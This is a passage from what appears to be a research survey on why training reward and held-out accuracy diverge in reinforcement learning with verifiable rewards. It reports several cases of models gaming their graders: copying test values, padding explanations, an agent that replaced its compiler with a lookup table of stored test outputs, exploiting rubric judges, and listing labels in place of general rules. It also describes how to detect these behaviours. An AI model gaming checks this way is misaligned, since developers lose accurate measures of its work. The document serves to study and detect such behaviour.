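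Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to look for copied test values and constant outputs. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 0.04 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 0.03 after fine-tuning and reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning. These increases could partly reflect a drop in genuine solutions, because the share excludes programs that failed the visible tests. The exact rates are also uncertain because agreement between the flagging model and human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

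A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not necessarily hard-coded. In one LeetCode example, a model wrote a general method for adding up time intervals that mishandled overlaps, which the visible tests didn't include. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise describes wrong programs that pass weak tests but look like honest attempts. The part of the gap attributed to the grader includes these errors too, so we can't tell from its size whether a model has adopted a cheating strategy.

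EleutherAI found that the tendency to use new exploits varies between model families. It fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them, so the two seemed about equally able to cheat. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

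### Padding an explanation

A model can also exploit a grader by giving real information that the grader should have penalized. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a program could compute exactly which of them determined the decision. The true reward combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cited).

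One weakened grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so citing nearly every feature was a safe way to score well. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 with this grader on 96 held-out cases, while its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision.

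The standard errors before and after training were about 0.02 each, so the fall of 0.064 is a little over two standard errors of the difference if the scores are independent. A second run ended lower, at 0.639. Two runs with the exact grader averaged 0.871, so the model also missed a large improvement by training with the weak grader. The held-out cases came from policies absent from training, so the padding carried over to new problems.

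A grader that checked only the final decision had a larger error but changed the model's behaviour less. It gave almost every explanation full marks from the start, so 137 of 150 steps produced no learning signal. The true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it began, so most of the final gap of 0.29 between this grader and the true reward existed before training. A grader that used a language model to identify the cited features did no measurable harm in its single run, because it ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

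The direction of the result was more reliable than its size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency grader always produced a lower true reward than the exact grader, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the differences ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, smaller than the average of 0.218 in the original experiments. Changes in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters did not explain why they were smaller.

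### When many problems accept the same wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested whether an exploit spreads more easily when it works on many problems. They used all 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9 and allowed 100 answers, from 00 to 99. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme, the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and at the other it was the same for all 64. The grader's error rate was the same in both cases, since it always accepted one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem.

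The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the researchers could compute the exact probability of every answer. They first trained it to solve some problems well and others poorly, and to occasionally give the wrong answers that the grader accepts. After this training, its accuracy was 0.441 and its hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over problems, was 0.128. If reinforcement learning preserved the original mix of right and wrong accepted answers, the hack fraction would stay at 0.128.

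When each problem had its own accepted error, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 after reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 0.974. When all the problems shared one accepted error, the hack fraction rose to 0.160, and accuracy was 0.840. The fall was consistent over ten runs, but the rise was not, since one run reached 0.56 and the median was only 0.11.

The explanation depends on the fact that all the problems train the same weights. Suppose the grader currently accepts a share $V$ of outputs on every problem. On a problem that accepts a particular wrong answer, that answer's reward is $1 - V$ above average, so training pushes it up. On a problem that rejects the answer, its reward is $V$ below average, so training pushes it down. If $m$ of $N$ problems accept the answer and all have equal influence, the net push is

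$$m(1-V) - (N-m)V = N\left(\frac{m}{N} - V\right)$$

If the grader accepts an error on only one problem, training on that problem makes the error slightly more likely, while training on each of the 63 others makes it less likely. If the grader accepts the error on every problem, the other problems don't counteract the increase. The formula is only a rough guide, because the model gives the wrong answer more often on some problems than others and the problems do not affect each other equally. Even a version that allowed for these differences predicted the direction of the effect between problems correctly only 70% of the time.

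A control experiment gives stronger evidence for the explanation. Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, so training on one problem could not affect another. The hack fraction no longer depended on how many problems shared an error.

The size of the training steps also had a large effect. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed at four learning rates.

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own error | All problems share one error |
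|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The shared error always did worse, but whether training amplified or suppressed an error depended on the learning rate. For their main results, Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate that nearly maximized the grader's reward, which was about 0.001. A developer who chose 0.003 would have seen almost the same reward and a far larger exploit.

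They also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted both kinds of error. One repair removed the shared wrong answer from all 64 problems, and the other removed the separate wrong answer from each. Both eliminated 64 errors, so counting errors would not distinguish them. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the shared error than after removing the separate ones. At 0.003, the difference was 38 points, with a standard error of 9. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not indicate which repair was better.

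The model was very small, the errors were planted, and training used all 64 problems, so none were held out to measure a gap. The result may still explain why the Countdown-Code exploit spread so far. Rewriting the test works on every problem, so training on any of them doesn't discourage it.

### An error on a single training problem

A wrong answer that the grader accepts on only one training problem is the hardest case to classify because learning it involves both memorization and a grader error, as with the faulty answer key described earlier. How much of the gap is attributed to each therefore depends on which is calculated first.

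Li and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training often suppresses such errors, because training on the other problems counteracts them. This protection fails with large steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, all ten runs amplified the separate errors, and accuracy ended at 0.275. By then, the model gave many problems their own wrong answers, which requires storing something about each problem.

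A faulty answer key is more dangerous than this experiment suggests. Li and colleagues' grader also always accepted the right answer, so the model could earn the reward by answering correctly. A wrong key normally rejects the right answer, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer 4 to their wind-pressure question. That question was the model's only training problem, so no other problem could counteract the error.

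Larger training sets don't remove the risk entirely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that replaced correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Although each error was specific to one problem, the errors lowered accuracy on problems outside the training set. Learning a wrong key can therefore look like memorization in the training scores, but it can also lower held-out accuracy, which memorizing a correct answer doesn't necessarily do.

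## Limits on what the model can do

A capacity limit isn't learned, unlike memorization, a narrow fit or a grader exploit. On its own, it flattens both training reward and held-out accuracy, so it can't explain a growing gap between them without some further condition.

### What a capacity limit predicts

Suppose a model can learn to solve at most 60% of the problems in a pool, and a developer splits the pool at random into training and held-out sets. If the training grader makes no mistakes and the model memorizes nothing, training reward and held-out accuracy both rise to 0.60 and stay there. The table shows where they would end under other conditions.

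| Added condition | Training reward | Held-out accuracy, reference grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Held-out problems come from a harder source, and the model can solve 45% of them | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The model memorizes answers to a quarter of the training problems it can't solve | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The grader accepts wrong outputs on half of the training problems it can't solve | 0.80 | 0.60 |

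If the held-out problems are harder than the training problems, the gap stops growing once the training reward reaches the ceiling set by the model's ability. Memorization and false positives can push the reward past that ceiling.

A capacity limit might also cause exploitation, because a model that can't earn reward honestly has only dishonest ways left. This argument depends on several premises, and evidence could refute each of them:

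- The model can't solve some of the training problems under any reward. This is false if the same starting model solves them after different training.
- On those problems, it sometimes produces a wrong output that the grader accepts. If it never does, it has no reward to learn from.
- The exploit spreads because no correct rollouts compete with it. If the model exploits the grader just as often on problems it can solve, inability is not the reason.

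If all three hold, a more capable model should exploit the same grader less on the same problems. The LeetCode loophole described earlier fits only partly, since the trained model replaced the tests in 14% of its outputs even though its solutions were correct.

### Does RLVR extend what a model can do?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes their existing solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued the latter in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained successors in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k at large $k$ to measure what each model could solve. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion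 parameters led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, instead raised the whole pass@k curve.

In their own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With all six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems from the same source stayed more than 42 points below the base model's pass@256. A model whose held-out accuracy has stalled may still be far below the ceiling under debate, so a plateau in pass@1 is weak evidence of a capacity limit.

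In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) questioned whether the curves really cross. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same outputs, so separate error bars can't establish a crossing. Yang instead required a confidence band for the whole curve to show both an early gain and a later loss. At ordinary token limits, only one of nine public models met this standard, and it failed after a correction for multiple tests. The nine included four models from the study by Yue and colleagues whose curves had all visibly crossed.

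Token limits also affected the result. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the curves did not cross at a limit of 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. The base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its outputs at the 8,000 limit and on 5.6% at the 32,000 limit.

Yang found a crossing for two 1.5B models but no supported loss for two 7B models, using the highest limit and 1,060 held-out competition problems. In controlled experiments, four GRPO runs from a single 1.5B model fell behind that model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The crossing therefore occurs for some models but is not a general rule.

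The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model almost always settled on one wrong answer. Training had opposite effects on two AIME problems that the base model had each solved in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Limited capacity can't explain that failure, because the same model had solved the problem before training.

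Training can also make some new problems solvable even when the net result is a loss. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. In the study of 20 passes through MATH described earlier, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more stopped being solvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

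Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO ignores such groups, so they used a rule that lowers the probability of every wrong rollout. The trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports an intermediate view. Replacing a few tokens in the base model's output with the trained model's choices kept most of the accuracy gain, so the base model could already generate most of a correct solution. But concentrating the base model's probability on its more likely outputs did not consistently reproduce the gain on AIME.

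### Combining skills

Synthetic tasks allow a more direct test, because the experimenter controls which skills the model has before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, modulo 10. Supervised training taught three small models to perform each operation perfectly in isolation. For some versions, this training also included 100 examples that combined the operations. GRPO then trained every version on combinations, with a checker that inspected each intermediate string.

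| Model | Combination examples | pass@64 before GRPO | pass@1 before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.180 | 0.064 → 0.452 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 0.073 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 → 0.476 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 0.633 | 0.548 → 0.979 |

The two Qwen models had both skills, but without examples of combining them, they never earned a reward they could learn from. A hundred such examples were enough to rule out limited capacity as the cause of their flat scores. In practice, the limit depended on whether a model produced a first success during training, which depended on the number of rollouts and the choice of problems as well as the model.

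Other studies disagree about how much preparation a model needs. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that reinforcement learning produced new combined strategies only if the model had first mastered the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems in supervised training learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen only the separate skills did not improve. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which models learned to combine two functions after practising each one alone. Gemma's result suggests that a few lucky successes may decide the outcome, which could reconcile these findings.

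*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only reweight what the model already samples. That is true of a single update, but all problems share the same weights, so success on easier problems can make solutions to harder ones likely enough to sample. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4B model trained only on the original problems scored 40.27% on three-part problems, and one also trained on two-part problems scored 69.39%. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved no mazes of five or more steps in up to 512 attempts before training, but could solve mazes of up to about six steps afterward.

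The evidence supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. RLVR often mainly reinforces solutions that the base model already finds, and it can make the model lose some rare ones. It can also make a model reliable on problems where its earlier success rate was too low to measure, so the base model's pass@k is not a fixed limit on what the trained model can solve.

### What a pass@k ceiling shows

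A model that fails a held-out problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it, because those failures only show that its success rate on that problem is probably below 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts on Qu's 150 held-out combinations, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%. But it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and training with GRPO raised its held-out score to 0.476.

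A model can also succeed at large $k$ without being able to solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they could judge the base model's solutions to six problems, and found at least one sound solution for five of them. Grader errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of outputs on a problem the model can't solve, pass@256 on that problem is 92%.

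To tell whether a ceiling on held-out accuracy explains the gap, the developer needs to measure the ceiling on the training problems too. If the untrained model has the same pass@256 on both sets, a difference in what it can solve is unlikely to be the cause of the part of the gap that comes from the change in problems. If its pass@256 is much lower on the held-out set, those problems are probably harder, and some of the gap would appear even without memorization.

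### SpecBench

Inability and exploitation are hardest to tell apart when a program passes simple tests and fails demanding ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents saw a specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features. For example, a database task had visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

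The experiment did not update any model's weights. Agents wrote programs, ran the visible tests and revised their work, and a search procedure used the visible scores to choose which programs to develop or keep. The two sets of tests score the same program, so the difference between their scores is the part of the gap that comes from the grader.

Visible scores were close to 100% for almost every model, but weaker models had much lower hidden scores. Longer programs had larger gaps between the two scores. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, though the $R^2$ was only 0.21.

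Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". They reason that the hidden tests add no requirements to the specification, so a correct program would pass both sets, and a positive gap must mean that the agent gamed the visible tests. But the gap shows only that the program is wrong. To conclude that the agent gamed the tests, we would also need to know that it could have written a correct one.

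Qu's Qwen models would have a reward hacking gap of 100 points, without having exploited anything, if the visible tests covered single operations and the hidden tests covered combinations of them. The mathematics models that Sun and colleagues trained had the same weakness with combinations. Small errors can also add up to a gap without any exploitation. If each feature works 97% of the time and failures are independent, a test that uses ten features passes only 74% of the time.

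Limited ability also explains why the gap is larger for weaker models and longer programs. A weak model can write each feature but not the shared structure that connects them, and a longer program has more connections. These trends don't rule out exploitation, because a weak model may also take shortcuts when it can't write the program properly.

Zhao and colleagues tested the role of incentives by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. If the agents had only lacked a reason to make features work together, the gap between visible and hidden test scores should have shrunk. It fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They concluded that some combinations were hard to implement. The database result is itself uncertain because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth 9 points. Harder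 visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, without any improvement in the program.

Individual programs are more informative than the average gap.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler, earlier program from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with disconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
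| Claude's C Compiler, built separately | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The table of stored outputs is a clear exploit. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the saved output. Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same search, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. This raised the visible score by 44 points and lowered the hidden score by 43, which meets the strict definition of reward hacking.

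Inability may still have contributed, because the real compiler passed only 53% of the visible tests, which left plenty of score to gain by cheating. But the agent had already produced a better program, so inability can't explain why the search ended with one that passed no hidden tests.

The database program is a more typical failure. Its features worked separately but did not share information, so a grouping operation could not find a column that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate hacking, and found deliberate exploits rare. The 65-point gap could reflect an honest attempt that failed, since there is no better program from the same agent for comparison.

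Claude's C Compiler shows that a gap can appear even when nobody optimizes against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of tests that contained only valid programs. Most of the hidden tests the compiler failed were invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its hidden score is probably too favourable, because about half of the hidden tests came from the collection it was built to pass. It passed over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, so at least one model in the benchmark can make features work together when it has enough time and guidance. The benchmark's searches typically lasted two to four hours, so some of their failures may be due to limited time rather than the model's limits.

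The size of the gap is also a poor measure of quality. On the C compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. A better measure would be the difference between the best hidden score of any program the search produced and the hidden score of the program it selected. For the stored table, that difference is at least 43 points, which is the loss from selecting on the visible tests. If the best program also fails, the search provides no evidence that the agent could have done better.

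### Changing the model while the problems and grader stay fixed

The models in SpecBench differ in training as well as ability. A cleaner test would vary capacity and keep the problems and grader the same.

One way to limit the model is to vary the rank of a LoRA adapter, which sets how many parameters training can change. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) varied the rank from 8 to 128 in a method that combines reward with distillation, and the mean reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8B model trained on hard mathematics problems scored 79.29% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. The paper attributes the collapse to unstable training at high ranks.

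These results and the 13-parameter experiment described earlier suggest that adapter size rarely limits how well a model learns to solve problems. Varying the rank is also a poor test of a capacity limit, because a small adapter restricts how much training can change the model but leaves its existing knowledge in place. A single score at each rank can't show whether the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy changed.

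A comparison across model sizes is more relevant. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the same programming problems, with the same exploitable tests and training budget. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on those tests and less than 0.1 on a complete set of tests.

| Model size | Final hack rate |
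|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.08 |
| 7B | 0.48 |
| 14B | 0.65 |

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some of the environments, true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. This is the opposite of what we would expect if inability were the main cause of exploitation. Finding and carrying out an exploit also takes ability, so a very weak model may fail at both the task and the exploit.

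This result does not necessarily contradict SpecBench, where weaker models had larger gaps, because the two studies count different failures. The database program that passed 35% of its hidden tests counts as a 65-point gap in SpecBench but would not count as a hack under Beigi and colleagues' definition. Weaker models may produce more programs that partly work, while stronger ones produce more that bypass the task. SpecBench also used no reinforcement learning, so its agents could not learn an exploit over many updates.

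## Re-grading the same outputs

A developer can measure how much of the gap comes from the grader without retraining the model. They score the model's existing outputs again with a reference grader and track how far its scores diverge from the training grader's during the run.

### The procedure

1. Draw one random sample of training problems and one of held-out problems, before any filtering by difficulty.
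2. At several checkpoints, starting with the untrained model, save the same number of outputs per problem, sampled under the same settings.
3. Score every saved output with both graders, leaving out bonuses for format and penalties for length.
4. At each checkpoint, subtract the reference score from the training grader's score. Count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs separately.
5. Compare the growth of this difference on training problems with its growth on held-out problems.

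Both graders score the same text, so problem difficulty, decoding settings and length limits can't cause the difference between their scores. If that difference grows equally on the training and held-out problems, it suggests the model has learned a behavior that carries over to new problems, such as exploiting the grader. Growth on the training problems alone suggests that the model has memorized wrong outputs that the grader accepts there.

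Re-grading does not separate the effects of memorized correct answers, a narrow fit and a difference in difficulty, which all fall in the problem part of the gap. The grader part also combines the effects of tricks, honest attempts whose mistakes the training grader misses, and the reference grader's own errors.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several graders. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o re-grade the model's answers to 1,000 training problems. One training grader combined fixed rules with a small language model that they had fine-tuned to verify answers. After about 450 steps, the reward from this grader rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text.

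Memorizing correct answers can't explain that result, because it would have raised both scores. The scores stayed close together when the grader used only rules or the small model without fine-tuning. Yet fine-tuning had improved the small model's precision and recall on a fixed set of answers, so anyone choosing a grader by that test would have picked the one that failed in training.

The procedure needs several checkpoints because it is hard to predict when a model will start exploiting its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built training graders with a known flaw. Each grader added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever the output contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Qwen3-4B began exploiting the bonus during training in six of eight settings, at points ranging from step 68 to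 step 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which re-grades outputs every 20 steps, points out that a fixed bias in a language model used as the reference grader only shifts its curve by a constant, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. But a grader's bias often changes as the outputs change. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a grader without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

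### A weak grader against three judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A criterion might require a response to list at least three symptoms. A language model graded each response against its rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately on medical and science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-graded the responses to 300 held-out prompts in each subject, using the same rubrics. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The training grader's reward kept rising almost to the end.

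To see what the model was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. Let $A_t$ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training grader credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous one. Let $B_t$ be the criteria in $A_t$ that all three judges reject. If criterion $c$ has weight $w_c$, the exploitation rate is

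$$E_t = \sum_{c \in B_t} w_c \Big/ \sum_{c \in A_t} w_c$$

If the grader newly credits 60 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 36 of them, the rate is 60%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Repeating the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same starting rate and a similar rise of about 25 points. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's judgment. With the weak grader, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it ended at 0.316. Each configuration ran only once, so the study can't show how much results vary between runs.

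Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size: the grader had accepted part of a compound requirement, treated something unstated as stated, or accepted a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training. The model therefore does not seem to have found one new way to exploit the grader.

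The exploitation rate moves much faster than measures based on all credited criteria, such as the share credited wrongly, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* calls the hacked share. Suppose a grader credits 400 of 1,000 criteria, 80 of them wrongly, and at the next checkpoint keeps all 400 and adds the 60 from the example above. The exploitation rate is 60%, but the hacked share rises only from 20% to 25%.

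A rise in the rate also doesn't prove that the model exploits the grader more. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong in one interval and 40 of 60 in a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 67% only because the model made less genuine progress. Some criteria will also gain or lose credit by chance, since each checkpoint writes a new response. The divergence between the two rewards is therefore stronger evidence that the grader part grew, and the exploitation rate helps to show when it grew.

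### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Three expensive judges for every criterion are often unaffordable. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and sampled ten responses per question. They then computed the average log-probability per token that the model gave each response with the rubric in the prompt, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$, and without it, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$. The signal is the average difference:

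$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{mean}\left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the model would give rubric-following answers even without the rubric.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). $\Delta$ also peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training grader's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The matching peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly in any case.

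This is consistent with the proof that training logs alone can't reveal false positives, because the rubric in the prompt adds outside information about what a good answer contains. The untrained model could already use that information. With the rubric in its prompt, it scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice the best score that training achieved without it. A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but a model that had reached a capacity limit might produce the same plateau.

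### When both graders use the same flawed rubric

Under the strong medical grader, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close, so re-grading revealed few problems. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the same three judges to compare responses from the trained and untrained models. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

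| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which gave the model more chances both to meet criteria and to make errors. A stronger judge applies such a rubric more accurately but still doesn't penalize errors that the rubric leaves out.

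The same judges made both comparisons, so the reversal comes from the change in grading criteria. When judges graded without the rubric, the instructions were to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one, which may have widened the preference for the untrained model. On HealthBench, whose rubrics include more penalties, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

With the strong grader, overall quality in medicine fell about half as far as with the weak grader, and in science it fell by 0.31 points instead of 1.65. But comparing the two graders' scores doesn't reveal the error they share. To see it, a developer would need a reference grader that doesn't use the rubric.

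### Renaming the objects

Some tasks allow a reference grader that needs no judge. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels. The ordinary grader checks whether the rule gives every listed train its correct label, so a model can pass by just listing the labels.

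The isomorphic perturbation test renames the trains and cars, leaves their properties unchanged, and checks the same output again without rerunning the model.

| Output | Original task: train0 has a red car and goes east, train1 has a blue car and goes west | Renamed task: t1 has a red car and goes east, t2 has a blue car and goes west |
|---|---|---|
| "A train goes east if it carries a red car" | passes | passes |
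| "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | passes | fails |

The list fails because the names train0 and train1 no longer exist. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but not the renamed one. The test is exact for answers that depend on names, but it can't catch every bad rule. For example, a model could list each train by its full set of properties instead of its name, and that list would pass both checks without being a general rule.

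Each model attempted 250 tasks at each of four levels of complexity. The table shows how many of its outputs were shortcuts.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
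| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Shortcuts became more common as tasks got harder. For GPT-5-mini, they also increased with reasoning effort, from 0 to 32 and then 83 (the paper's text gives 84). Genuine solutions to hard tasks rose too, from 8% at low effort to 23% and then 44%, but the share of accepted outputs on those tasks that were wrong still grew, from zero to 24% and then 35%.

The ordinary grader would have ranked some models in the wrong order. On hard tasks, it would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5-nano's outputs and 50% of GPT-5's, but GPT-5-nano solved 3% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 50%.

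None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. Two of the models trained with it, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also produced none, so RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained.

They tested the cause more directly with two training runs of about 500 steps, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3. One run used the ordinary check as its reward and the other used the renamed check, but both checks scored the outputs of each run. With the ordinary check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 on a scale of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near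 zero.

This is strong evidence that the flaw in the grader caused the shortcuts, because nothing else differed between the runs, but it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of task. The grader part became very large, but the renamed score stalled rather than fell, so the run doesn't meet the strict definition of reward hacking.

### Errors in the reference grader

Most tasks have no exact check of this kind, and an imperfect reference grader can create a gap or hide one.

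Rule-based mathematics graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that when three common graders accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time. But the graders accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and only 78% on one difficult dataset. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the answer or the answer key as the main cause of such rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

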